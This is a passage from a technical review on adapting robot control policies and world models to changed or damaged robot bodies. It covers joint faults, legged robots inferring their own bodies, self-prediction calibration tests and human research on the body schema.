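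The method first runs π0 on four calibration tasks with both bodies and keeps the chunks from successful attempts. For the grocery tasks, this took about 23 attempts per task on the target. A classifier with 0.8 million weights (π0 has 3 billion) then learns to distinguish the two sets of chunks at every noise level. Its output $\ell(x,t)$ estimates the logarithm of the ratio of a noisy chunk's probability among the target's successes to its probability among the source's. The noise level $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished plan).

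For this type of policy, the velocities that would produce the two sets of chunks differ by exactly

$$v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}} = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla_x \log\frac{q_{\text{target}}(x,t)}{q_{\text{source}}(x,t)},$$

where $q$ is the density of noisy chunks on each body. Guidance puts $\ell$ in place of the logarithm, multiplies the correction by a weight of 1, 2 or 4, and adds it to π0's velocity at every step. A cap keeps each correction below 20% of π0's own velocity. π0 still chooses which object to reach for, while the classifier bends the plan toward movements that worked on the target. The classifier sees no images or instructions, so it can learn how successful plans differ on average, but not what a particular scene requires.

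Han and Niranjani tested guidance on tasks for which they had collected no target data. Over 12 pairings of an altered controller with a set of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 72% to 80%. Eleven pairings improved, five of them significantly after correction for multiple tests. With half stiffness and a 0.3-second delay, success on the grocery tasks rose from 73% to 93%. The gradient seems to be essential, because using the same classifier to choose the best of several ordinary π0 plans gave no clear gain, as the plans were too alike.

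#### Weak and locked wrists

Guidance raised success on a Kinova arm with a weakened wrist from 70% to 85%, but lowered it from 41% to 25% on a Sawyer arm. On a Panda whose wrist couldn't roll, guidance lowered success from 68.5% to 36%, because many of the guided plans required that motion. Switching guidance on only after the gripper first closed brought success back to 67%, so most of the harm came during the approach. Guidance raised success by an average of 0.3 percentage points across the first 12 bodies tried on the grocery tasks, including those with altered controllers.

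A user therefore needs to know in advance when to apply guidance. Before testing, Han and Niranjani registered a rule to use guidance only if it improved success on the calibration tasks by at least 10 points. To pass, the rule had to be right on seven of the eight bodies that guidance clearly helped or harmed, but it was right on only five. It blocked guidance on all three bodies that guidance harmed, but also on three that it helped. With only 80 calibration attempts per setting, chance differences were too large for the rule to tell helped bodies from harmed ones.

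They also tested a KUKA arm with and without a weakened wrist, to separate the effect of a new arm from the effect of weaker motors. π0 succeeded in 87.5% of 80 attempts with the wrist at full strength, even though the arm looked different and had different link lengths. When the wrist motors were reduced to 25% strength, it succeeded in 36.3% of attempts from the same starting positions. A team that had tested only the weakened KUKA might have blamed the arm's new shape and collected demonstrations instead of strengthening the wrist, which was the better fix.

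On the weak KUKA, guidance raised success from 42% to 52.5% in the main test. Guided π0 also solved a calibration task that the unguided policy had never solved. Adding the guided successes to the classifier's training data raised the average to 70.7%, compared with 57.8% for a similar amount of extra unguided data.

When the fault is known, a simpler correction may work better. For a pure delay of four steps, Han and Niranjani sent the action π0 had planned for four steps later. This correction succeeded in 97.5% of attempts, the same rate as on the original body, while guidance reached about 86% with twice the time limit. All these results come from simulation with a single policy.

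### Locked and worn joints

The effect of a faulty joint depends heavily on which joint it is. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked each of a simulated Panda arm's seven joints in turn. The π0.5 policy's success rate fell from 96.6% to an average of 48.4%. It was zero with the shoulder locked and 5.1% with the elbow locked, but over 85% with the forearm or wrist joint locked.

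Some of those tasks were physically impossible, so the study also tested increased joint friction, which leaves every posture geometrically reachable. With friction at 150 times its normal value, the average success rate was 61.4%, but it was only 9.6% when the fault was in the elbow. The motor may not have been strong enough to move that elbow properly, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the lost performance a better policy could recover.

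In another test, Jo and colleagues locked a joint for part of an attempt and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often π0.5 finished the task, even though the arm was working normally again. They also tried correcting individual movements while a joint was locked. They specified the locked joint in an inverse-kinematics solver, which brought the hand as close as possible to each commanded pose. Average success was 46.8%, slightly lower than with no correction.

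J-PARC infers the faulty joint from the last six steps of joint movement and adds a correction to the hand's commanded position. It learns the corrections by steering the faulty arm back to the path the healthy arm took. Average success with a locked joint rose from 48.4% to 55.2%. Success also rose under heavy friction, which wasn't in the training data, but stayed at zero with the shoulder locked. On a real WidowX arm moving a bowl, the original policy failed every time with either of two joints locked, while J-PARC succeeded in most trials. The method needs recordings of the healthy robot doing the same task.

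Arslan and Erkent (2026), in *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control*, instead gave a small VLA policy an extra input for the health of each of the robot's seven joints, from 1 for healthy to 0 for locked. Lower values meant both a weaker motor and a smaller range of movement. The researchers trained fewer than a million weights, counting both new and existing ones, on 178 simulated episodes, 128 of them with a fault.

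With the shoulder weakened by 30%, success rose from 45% to 89%, and with the elbow weakened by half, it rose from 0% to 34%. But the new policy had trouble with joints that the original had handled well. With the base joint weakened by 90%, for example, success fell from 100% to 71%. Averaging the published results over all seven joints and four levels of weakness gives a success rate of 68.9% for the original policy and 67.3% for the new one, so the gains on the shoulder and elbow didn't raise overall performance. Arslan and Erkent blame the small dataset, which had few examples of faults the original policy could handle. They also didn't test the new policy with false health values. Such a test would show how much the policy relies on them.

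### Walking robots that infer their own body

Walking policies have handled much larger changes. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy by trial and error on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives only up to 18 seconds of past joint readings and commands, with no description of its body.

With one knee locked, a real four-legged Unitree robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before it switched to large thigh swings, which moved it forward. A version that stood on two legs without ankle motors fell at first but walked stably on its third attempt, using its memory of the falls. These demonstrations came without success rates. In more systematic simulated tests on ten unseen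 robots, the policy covered 96% of the distance to its goal on average, compared with 99% for policies trained on each robot. A policy given the robot's geometry but only a short memory covered 78%.

More recent systems can adapt faster to narrower changes. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) estimates explicit body measurements from a short history and passes them to the walking policy. A real Unitree Go2 adapted within half a second to a fully locked leg and a 5 kg load. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) gets a four-legged robot to walk after one knee loses power. In its tests, adding one past observation gave most of the benefit of a longer history.

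*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) took its information about the body from the robot's description file, as the thousand-body walking study did, and controlled robots with two, three or four legs. This suits a planned change of robot, but the file won't show that a knee has just failed. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) cautions that policies that instead infer the body from motion learn correlations between recent motion and the simulator's settings, and that these may not hold when the real body falls outside the training range.

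### Why legs have adapted more readily than hands

The main reason is probably training. Walking policies train on thousands of altered bodies in simulation and learn by trial and error, while most VLAs copy demonstrations from robots without faults. Those demonstrations rarely show what to do when a joint doesn't respond. Simulating a foot on the ground is also easier than simulating fingers on cloth or a slippery carton.

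Many VLAs also take only the current observation as input, although J-PARC's success with six steps of joint movement suggests that a short memory is enough to identify a faulty joint. Some make little use of the arm's reported position. When Cui, Wang and colleagues completely corrupted that reading for OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate on one set of tasks didn't change.

Walking also tolerates more error than grasping. A robot can follow a command to move forward at a certain speed with many different gaits, and a four-legged robot can manage on three legs. To grasp an object, a robot has to place its fingers within a centimetre or so of the right spot, and if the arm's shoulder locks, it has no second one to use instead. A robot can often get up and try again after a fall, but it can't retry a grasp if the glass it dropped has broken.

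The same training method can work for robot hands when the simulator is good enough. For example, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) trained a policy for a dexterous hand in simulation while varying the motors' strength, gains and gear play, then ran it on a real hand.

### What to measure on the target

An engineer can make the first measurements with the policy switched off. If the source robot is available, the engineer should take the same measurements on it, because the policy's commands are suited to how that robot responds.

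A step response shows how quickly and accurately each joint moves. The engineer commands a jump of a few degrees and records the time to get there, any overshoot and the final error. *The Open Ant* (2026) measured stiffness directly by pushing a joint out of position and recording the torque pushing back. Moving the joint back and forth at increasing frequencies helps separate the effects of damping, inertia and delay. According to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), damping mainly changes the size of the response at low frequencies and inertia at high ones, while delay makes the motion lag further behind as frequency rises. Fitting a motor model doesn't necessarily require torque sensors. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) fitted one to joint positions alone and predicted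 motion with about half the error of a model built from test-stand data.

Delay has several sources, which need separate measurements. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) played the same movement on a real hand and in simulation, then found the time shifts that best aligned the two. This gave separate delays for commands, joint readings and the wrist camera. The policy's computing time adds to these delays. If the target's commands take effect four steps later than the source's, the engineer can try sending actions from four steps further into the chunk.

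Torque margin is the difference between what a motor can supply and what the task needs. The engineer holds the heaviest object with the arm in its least favourable posture, reads the torque at each joint, and compares it with the limit. The arm also needs a test at working speed, because a motor's available torque falls as it turns faster, roughly as

$$\tau_{\max} = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{|\dot q|}{\dot q_{\max}}\right),$$

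where $\tau_0$ is the torque at standstill and $\dot q_{\max}$ the top speed without a load. A wrist that can supply 4 N·m at rest has only 2 N·m left at half its top speed.

Backlash is play in the gears, which lets a joint move slightly without the motor turning. A sensor on the motor side can't detect it, so the engineer holds the motor still, rocks the link gently and measures the link's movement with an external instrument. Half a degree of play at the shoulder lets the hand of a 60 cm arm move about 5 mm.

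Good results on all four measurements don't guarantee a stable robot. In tests by Bronars and colleagues, stiff, heavily damped gains produced the most accurate motor models, with less than a tenth of the error of other settings, but also the most vibration once a policy was in control. The last measurement therefore needs the policy running, with the arm clear of people and objects. Bronars and colleagues recorded joint speeds over the final two seconds of a reaching movement, when the arm should be still. The standard deviation was typically 0.001 radians per second for a settled arm and 0.675 for a vibrating one, and they counted anything above 0.04 as a failure.

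## Testing whether the robot can still predict its own body

An arm can pass every joint test and still put its hand in the wrong place. A joint sensor measures an angle, so it can't detect that a link is longer than the description file lists or that the sensor's zero is a few degrees off. To catch such faults, engineers have to compare the whole arm's actual position with the one a self-model predicts. For two decades, roboticists have built robots that make this comparison, mostly to deal with damage, and a change of body poses much the same problem.

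### Robots that learn their own shape

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out its own body plan. It had eight motorised joints with angle sensors, and two tilt sensors on its main body. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Software then searched for 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated robot with its own arrangement of limbs, that would have tilted the same way. For the next movement, the software chose one for which the candidates predicted different tilts, to rule some of them out. After 16 movements, the software used the most accurate candidate to plan a way of walking.

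When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process from its best model, keeping the layout of the limbs but letting their sizes change. After 16 more movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length (actually 9.7 cm) was off by 2.2 cm on average. With randomly chosen movements, the average error was 4.6 or 5.6 cm, depending on the method, so choosing informative movements clearly helped. The robot then moved forward with a new gait. It is designed to restart the modelling when sensor readings become unexpected or it receives an outside signal. The experiments measured how well the robot diagnosed the damage, but not how reliably it would notice damage by itself.

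A robot with no description of its body can't calculate how wrong its self-model is. The Cornell team found that disagreement among candidate self-models can partly substitute for this calculation, since it had a correlation of 0.43 with the true error. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that the self-models are accurate.

The Cornell robot checked its self-model only against the tilt of its body. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the whole shape of a WidowX arm. Given four joint angles and a point in space, the network outputs the distance from that point to the arm's surface. Five depth cameras recorded 7,888 poses of the real arm, which took about 8 seconds per pose and about 17 hours in total. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace.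 In simulation, the researchers used the self-model to plan paths around a block. Of the 95 paths it predicted to be clear, 92 were.

Learning the whole shape also improved predictions of the end effector's position. A network that reused the self-model's features located the end effector to within 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for the same network trained from scratch.

To imitate damage, Chen and colleagues unplugged one motor's data cable, which left its joint stuck at 90°, and in a separate test attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. In both cases, the predicted and observed shapes differed much more than they had on the intact arm. The software then searched for the joint angles that best explained the observed shape. With the disconnected motor, one joint's inferred angle stayed near 90° whatever the command. With the stick, the inferred angles matched the commands, which indicated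 that the arm's shape had changed. This diagnosis assumes that only one of the two faults is present. Retraining needed 50 new poses and about eight minutes of computing. Recording those poses would take roughly seven more minutes at the earlier pace.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Their network predicts which points in space a four-joint arm fills and which of those the camera can see. Software turns the predictions into a silhouette and compares it with the real image. After developing the model with 10,000 images, they replaced a straight link with a bent one. The predicted silhouette no longer covered the arm, which revealed the damage. They then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and the error fell during retraining until the silhouette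 covered the arm again.

The camera stood 1 m away with a 42° field of view, and the images were 100 pixels wide, so each pixel covered about 8 mm at the arm. A fault that moves the hand by 5 mm would shift its outline by less than a pixel. The arm was also painted black and placed against a plain background, a setup few workplaces could reproduce.

The two visual methods differ in which faults they can find. Hu and colleagues saved an image only after every joint sensor read within 0.5° of its target, so their model relates shape to the angles the arm reached. A weak motor that stops short would not change that relation. Chen and colleagues found the dead motor because they compared the observed shape with the commands. All these demonstrations cover a handful of faults, too few to show how often a healthy robot would set off a false alarm.

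Self-models of this kind now extend to humanoids. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) used one to make a robot with 29 joints copy human postures. Over 50 poses, body parts ended up an average of 36 mm from their targets, or 2.7% of the robot's height. That figure may include both errors in the self-model and misses on targets the robot couldn't physically reach.

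### World models on unfamiliar robots

Each of those robots relearned a body from its own data. After a zero-shot transfer, predictions have to work on a body that never appeared in training. *XEWorld* (August 2026) tested this with world models, whose predictions include the robot.

One study simulated five two-armed robots doing 25 tasks, with the same objects, lighting and camera position for every robot. It trained a video generator with about five billion parameters on three of the robots (ALOHA-AgileX, ARX-X5 and UR5) and held out the Franka and the Piper. The two held-out robots differ from the other three by about the same amount in the volume their arms can reach, but the Franka looks much less like those three than the Piper does.

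The model predicts the video from the first image and the commands that follow. The table gives four scores for each held-out robot. Image error is a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Outline overlap, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the robot's predicted silhouette matches the true one. The other two scores are average errors in pixels, one for points on the robot's links and one for the objects it moves. The images are 320 pixels wide.

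| What the model received (Franka / Piper) | Image error | Outline overlap | Link error | Object error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.254 / 0.228 | 0.534 / 0.358 | 32.4 / 39.1 | 15.4 / 15.4 |
| Drawing of the hand's position and axes | 0.221 / 0.167 | 0.634 / 0.530 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 14.3 / 10.8 |
| Robot's outline in every frame | 0.207 / 0.105 | 0.818 / 0.807 | 16.7 / 12.0 | 16.2 / 8.2 |
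| Optical flow | 0.180 / 0.097 | 0.667 / 0.773 | 21.6 / 12.5 | 16.1 / 8.7 |
| Optical flow and nine pictures of the robot | 0.167 / 0.090 | 0.679 / 0.777 | 21.3 / 12.5 | 15.8 / 8.3 |
| Optical flow and a rendering for every frame | 0.106 / 0.069 | 0.815 / 0.836 | 17.4 / 12.1 | 16.2 / 7.6 |
| Optical flow and nine pictures, after fine-tuning on 75 episodes | 0.102 / 0.053 | 0.758 / 0.817 | 20.7 / 12.6 | 16.9 / 7.8 |

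Joint angles gave by far the worst outlines and link positions, and the unseen robots often warped or dissolved when they touched an object. The other inputs show the coming motion as images. Optical flow, for example, records how far each of the robot's pixels moves between frames. Software computes all of these images from the commands, the robot's description file and the camera's position. This software serves as an explicit self-model that calculates where the arm will go, so the world model mainly has to draw it.

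One picture of the new robot cut the image error around the robot by 7 or 8%. Eight more pictures reduced it almost no further, and a clip of the robot moving its joints did slightly worse than the still pictures. A rendering of the robot in the correct posture for every frame cut the error by about half. Those postures come from forward kinematics, so this gain also depends on an explicit self-model.

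The model could draw the robot correctly and still mispredict what the robot would do to objects. On the Franka, the object error stayed between 14 and 17 pixels with every input, even when the robot's outline was good. On the Piper, the object error fell by about half when the model received images of the motion instead of joint angles.

Fine-tuning had a similar limit. Training on 75 episodes from the new robot lowered the image error by about 40%, but the Franka's link error fell only from 21.3 to 20.7 pixels, and its object error rose slightly. The fine-tuned model made the Franka look more realistic but predicted its motion hardly any better, so an engineer who judged the model by its video would overestimate the improvement.

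Fine-tuning also worsened predictions for robots the model had already learned. Fine-tuning on just 25 Franka episodes raised the UR5's image error by 69%. The complete scores suggest milder damage than the "catastrophic forgetting" the study describes. The UR5's outline overlap fell only from 0.811 to 0.799, and its link error rose from 16.4 to 18.1 pixels, so the model mainly got worse at predicting how the UR5 looks. Fine-tuning on the Piper raised the UR5's image error by 33 to 40% but slightly lowered its link error. The fine-tuning data included nothing from the old robots, so mixing some in is the obvious remedy to try.

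The study also tested what makes a robot hard to predict by training five versions of the model, each with a different robot held out. Image error had a correlation of 0.81 with how different the held-out robot looked, and 0.55 with how different its reachable space was. The study concludes that current world models match visual patterns and don't learn how arms move. But with only five robots, a correlation of 0.81 could arise by chance (p = 0.075), and the scores for motion are mixed. Robots that looked less familiar tended to have larger object errors (a correlation of 0.61) and fewer link points close to their true positions (0.65), but their average link error was, if anything, slightly lower. The ALOHA robot, which looks least like the others, had the highest image error and the fewest link points within a tolerance that scales with the robot's size in the image, yet it also had the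 lowest average link error, at 7.4 pixels. The model will probably draw an unfamiliar-looking robot badly, but this experiment doesn't show whether it will also predict the robot's motion badly.

Three other world models fine-tuned on the same data also did worse on the held-out robots, so the problem is not limited to one design. Their image errors were 38 to 90% higher on the Franka than on the training robots.

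### Three unseen hands

For *DexLatentWorld*, Mohan, Huang and Potamias (2026) replaced images with 3D points on the hands, the object and the table. Their world model predicts how far each point will move over the next second. They used software to transfer hand movements from recordings of people handling objects to robot hands. They trained the model on data from the human hands and eight robot hands, and used three more robot hands (SVH, DG-5F and Dex3) only for testing.

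The model's action input is a set of 32 numbers rather than joint commands. A second network computes these numbers from the change between two successive scenes. In the main test, the researchers took the numbers from one hand's movement and applied them to another hand in its own starting position. Errors on the unseen hands were broadly similar to those on the trained hands, and far below the 49.5 mm error from predicting no motion. When the action came from the same recording, errors on the trained hands averaged 7.9 mm for moving points on the hand and 13.6 mm for moving points on the object.

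This result looks much better than those for *XEWorld*, but the test is easier. The starting points give the model the new hand's exact shape, and points have no colour or texture that could be unfamiliar. The action numbers describe a motion that has already happened, so the model never has to work out what a joint command will do. The object also follows its path from the human recording whichever hand holds it, so a hand too weak to lift a carton would still appear to carry it. The experiment shows that predictions of geometry can carry over to new hands, but it provides little evidence about forces.

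The quality of the measurements can matter more than which hand the robot has. In simulated kitchens, where two depth cameras supplied the scene's points, the error on an Allegro hand was 60.6 mm, even though the training data included that hand. Fine-tuning on 11 minutes of random movement reduced the error to 17.8 mm.

Mohan and colleagues also used the original model, without fine-tuning, to control a real UR7e arm with an unfamiliar five-fingered Sharpa hand. It succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts. Success rates ranged from 10 out of 10 for pushing a tissue box to 7 out of 10 for lifting a cup. Forward kinematics supplied the points on the hand, and inverse kinematics converted the predicted points into joint targets. As with *XEWorld*, prediction worked on the new body when an explicit model of that body supplied the geometry. If the description file is wrong, both the points and the joint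 targets will be wrong.

### Whether a policy has a self-model at all

Most VLAs output actions but no predictions, so there is nothing to compare with a measurement. Researchers instead look for self-knowledge inside the network with probes, small models trained to read some fact from its internal features. If a probe can identify which robot the network is controlling, that doesn't necessarily mean the network represents its body.

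*Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026), a companion to the 812-pair study, shows why this can be a mistake. A probe of a released VLA identified which of five robots from the Open X-Embodiment data was in use with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with 20% for guessing. The same kind of probe did equally well on raw camera images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Images that small show little detail of a robot, but each dataset came from a different laboratory, and the camera and background are enough to tell them apart. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the VLA represents a body. The feature plots that Zha and colleagues used to compare robots call for the same caution.

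A linear probe can also miss information that the features contain. In another network from the same programme, trained to hide which of three bodies it was controlling, a linear probe identified the body 39.6% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. A more flexible probe reached 98.3% on the same features. *DexLatentWorld* reports that a classifier identified the robot hand from the action numbers only 26.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% from the scene features. That classifier was also linear, so a more flexible one might identify the hand from the action numbers more often.

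In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes on OpenVLA's internal features to predict how its representation of the scene would change 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps later, using 400 simulated episodes. These probes consistently beat probes trained on the network's input embeddings, which is reasonable evidence that the inner layers carry information about what happens next. But the probes predicted changes in a summary of the whole scene, including the objects, not just the arm. The features also carry information about the policy's next command. Since the probes saw only one arm, they could learn how that arm usually responds to each command, even if the policy has no separate model of the arm.

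A better test would change the body in a way the camera can't see, such as by weakening a simulated motor, and check whether the predictions encoded in the features change to match. A policy that uses only the current observation would fail this test at first.

*HumanCLAW* (2026) tested behaviour by having nine general vision-language models steer a body with arms and legs from first-person images. The study attributed 81% of object-handling failures and 34% of navigation failures to poor awareness of the body. Legs and feet hit something in 28 to 45% of steps, sometimes an obstacle that had been in view for several frames. The models received no joint readings or contact signals, so the set-up accounts for some of these problems, and policies trained on robot data may do better.

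Explicitly training a policy to predict its own body can improve its performance. *$\zeta_0$* (2026) trains humanoid policies to predict their future body measurements along with future images. Removing the body predictions lowered average success over seven tasks by 6.4 percentage points in a version built on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and by 2.1 points in a version built on another policy. With GR00T, success fell by 10 to 13 points on tasks such as football and moving a box, but didn't fall on opening a door or sitting on a sofa. The researchers point out that a head camera often can't show how the body responds to contact. Engineers can also check such a policy's body predictions against the joint sensors on a new robot.

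For other policies, it is safest to assume that whatever the weights encode about the old body won't adjust to the new one. The practical test should therefore target the explicit self-model, which converts the policy's commands and joint readings.

### A self-prediction test

The engineer attaches markers to the base, elbow, wrist and fingertips, and records them with a calibrated external camera. With the policy off and people out of reach, software moves the joints by a few degrees at random from a range of starting postures. After each movement, the arm settles and the camera measures every marker. For marker $i$, the self-prediction error is

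$$e_i = \lVert \hat p_i(q) - p_i \rVert,$$

where $\hat p_i(q)$ is the position that the self-model predicts from the joint angles $q$, and $p_i$ is the measured position.

It helps to calculate the error twice, once with the measured joint angles and once with the commanded ones. If only the prediction from the commanded angles is wrong, the joints aren't reaching their targets, and the motors or the servo need checking. If both predictions are wrong, the likely causes are the link lengths, the joint zeros or the camera calibration.

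To set the threshold, the engineer should run the same movements on the source robot with the same camera and take the 95th percentile of each marker's error as that marker's limit. The policy learned from a robot with errors of this size, so similar errors on the target shouldn't cause it new difficulty.

By definition, a healthy robot exceeds that limit in about 5% of poses, or two or three out of 50, so one large error shouldn't raise an alarm. If the poses were independent, seven or more such errors in 50 poses would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But neighbouring poses have similar errors, so repeated runs on the source robot will give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate.

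A badly calibrated source robot makes the limit too loose. If its hand was typically 2 cm off, a target robot with the same error would pass, even though 2 cm is too much for inserting a plug. The engineer should also compare the errors with the precision the task requires. When the source robot isn't available, the engineer has to base the limit on that precision.

A second run, with the camera recording while the arm moves, can reveal delay. With a lag of 0.1 seconds, a hand moving at 20 cm per second is 2 cm behind its predicted position, and the error disappears when the hand stops. For policies that output relative steps, testers should also use this run to measure how much of each step the hand completes before the next command arrives, and compare the result with the source robot's.

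### What the pattern of errors reveals

Suppose a planar arm's description file lists an upper link of $l_1 = 0.40$ m and a forearm of $l_2 = 0.30$ m, but the forearm is really 0.36 m long, perhaps because someone fitted a longer gripper. In every pose, the tip is then 6 cm further along the forearm than predicted.

Now suppose that the lengths are right but the shoulder's zero is off by $\delta = 5°$. The whole arm is rotated about the shoulder, so the tip error depends on its distance $r$ from the shoulder:

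$$e = 2r\sin\frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad r = \sqrt{l_1^2 + l_2^2 + 2\,l_1 l_2\cos\theta_2},$$

where $\theta_2$ is the elbow's bend, with zero meaning straight. At a reach of 0.65 m, the error is about 5.7 cm. The joint sensors show nothing wrong in either case, because every joint reports that it has reached its target.

| Elbow bend | Predicted reach | Tip error, forearm 6 cm too long | Tip error, shoulder 5° off | Tip error, elbow 5° off |
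|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.70 m | 6.0 cm | 6.1 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 44° | 0.65 m | 6.0 cm | 5.7 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 90° | 0.50 m | 6.0 cm | 4.4 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 132° | 0.30 m | 6.0 cm | 2.6 cm | 2.6 cm |

With the arm nearly straight, the long forearm and the shoulder offset produce errors within a few millimetres of each other, which a cheap camera might not distinguish. Bending the elbow to 132° makes the errors differ by more than 3 cm. An engineer can add a few poses like this, in which the suspected faults would produce different errors. The Cornell robot chose its movements on the same principle.

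A wrong forearm length and an elbow offset both produce an error of constant size, but the direction of the error distinguishes them. A wrong length shifts the tip along the forearm, while a small elbow offset shifts it almost at right angles to the forearm. The elbow marker stays where predicted in both cases, but is 3.5 cm off when the shoulder is at fault. If the camera has shifted sideways, every marker, including the one on the base, moves by the same amount in the same direction.

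Real arms may have several small faults together. The engineer can estimate them all at once by fitting the measured tip errors to

$$\Delta p \approx u_1\,\Delta l_1 + u_{12}\,\Delta l_2 + (l_1 n_1 + l_2 n_{12})\,\delta_1 + l_2 n_{12}\,\delta_2.$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_{12}$ are unit vectors along the upper link and the forearm, $n_1$ and $n_{12}$ are the same vectors turned by 90°, $\Delta l_1$ and $\Delta l_2$ are the length errors, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the joint offsets in radians. Each pose gives two equations for the four unknowns. The elbow angle has to vary between poses, because with a fixed elbow the arm turns about the shoulder as one rigid shape, and 50 poses give no more information than one.

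The engineer then corrects the description file or the joint zeros and repeats the test with new poses. If the errors are still above the limit, the cause is something the equation doesn't include, such as a loose gripper mount or a link that flexes under load. If the errors fall below the limit, the policy may not need retraining, because the software that converts its commands now has the right geometry.

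Records of earlier trials need correcting too. An attempt logged as a failed grasp with the hand at the cup may have been a grasp 6 cm past it. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a system that makes such corrections automatically for a vision-language model controlling a robot. It builds a partial model of the body from one recorded movement unrelated to the task, and checks the robot's response after each action. It stores its estimate of the body separately from what happened in each attempt, so when the estimate changes, it can reinterpret the conditions of an old attempt without altering the recorded outcome.

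## What people and animals show about acting with a changed body

Most people keep moving well when their bodies change, as when they grow, put on heavy boots or pick up a rake. Experimenters have deliberately made such changes in people and monkeys and recorded the resulting errors. Their results help engineers judge which of a robot's errors should fade, which are harmless, and which will last until somebody fixes them.

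### Body schema and body image

The idea of a body schema comes from *Sensory Disturbances from Cerebral Lesions* (1911), in which the London neurologists Head and Holmes studied how brain damage disturbs bodily sensation. They proposed that the brain maintains a postural schema, which registers the body's current position, and a superficial schema, which is used to locate touches on the skin. They thought a schema could include objects that move with the body, such as the feather on a woman's hat.

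Later researchers separated the body schema from the body image. *Body schema or the body as its own best model* (Hoffmann, 2022) adopts definitions in which the schema consists of sensory and motor capacities that work without awareness, while the image consists of a person's perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about their own body. A person relies mainly on the schema to find a light switch in the dark, and mainly on the image to guess whether a coat will fit.

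Researchers dispute whether these are distinct. The rubber-hand illusion suggests they are. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's hidden real hand at the same time, until the person feels that the rubber hand is their own and that their real hand is closer to the rubber hand than it actually is. Yet *Tool Embodiment* reports that people under this illusion still reach accurately with the real hand.

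By contrast, *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) calls the distinction "quite blurry", because the way a limb looks affects where a person feels it is. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) describes three competing ways of dividing body representations. One of them separates long-term knowledge, such as the length of the forearm, from a short-term estimate of where the forearm is now. Robots have the same division, between the description file and the current joint readings.

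An engineer may learn little about one ability by testing another, however many representations the brain has. For example, accurate reaching is poor evidence that someone knows the size of their arm.

### A rake and a grabber

The best-known experiment on tool use is *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura, 1996). The researchers spent about two weeks training macaques to pull in distant food with a rake. They then recorded from neurons that responded both to touch on the hand and to the sight of objects near it. After a monkey had used the rake, some of these neurons also responded to the sight of objects along the rake's length, or anywhere the rake could reach. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the change faded when the monkey went back to using its hand.

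Iriki and colleagues suggested that the rake had become part of the hand's schema. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) raises several objections. The experiment used only two monkeys, and the experimenters tested the neurons by moving pieces of food. The responses disappeared when they used inedible objects, so the neurons may have been signalling that the monkey could now get the food. The monkey may also have tensed its muscles slightly, which nobody recorded. The hypothesis also predicts how far the responses should extend, but nobody measured this precisely.

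Tests of the same idea in people have been inconclusive. In *Does tool use extend peripersonal space?*, Holmes (2012) re-analysed seven experiments that measured how lights near a tool interfere with judgements about touches on the hand. The results broadly supported the view that tools don't literally extend the brain's representation of the space around the hand. But the effects were small, the experiments had little statistical power, and Holmes doubted that the task could answer the question.

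In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2009), fourteen people reached for a block 35 cm away with their bare hand before and after using a 40 cm mechanical grabber. Afterwards, they took longer to reach their top speed, their top speed was lower, and the whole movement lasted longer. The way they opened and closed their fingers didn't change. Pointing movements also slowed, although nobody had practised pointing with the tool.

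A second group of 18 people showed much the same result. To rule out tiredness as the cause, the experimenters had 17 others practise with a 300 g wrist weight, as heavy as the grabber, and their movements didn't change. In a fourth experiment, 12 blindfolded people used their left index finger to point to where they had been touched on the right arm. After they used the grabber, the places they pointed to for the elbow and middle fingertip were further apart than before, as if the arm had grown longer.

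In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the neuroscientist Michael Arbib suggested instead that people may move more slowly after putting down a tool because they are less confident. Cardinali replied that the participants had used the grabber well from the start, with no sign of learning. Later findings by Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2019), in *Somatosensory-guided tool use modifies arm representation for action*, also favour the longer-arm explanation. Blindfolded people who had never seen the tool showed the same slowing, and people with naturally long arms move in a similar way.

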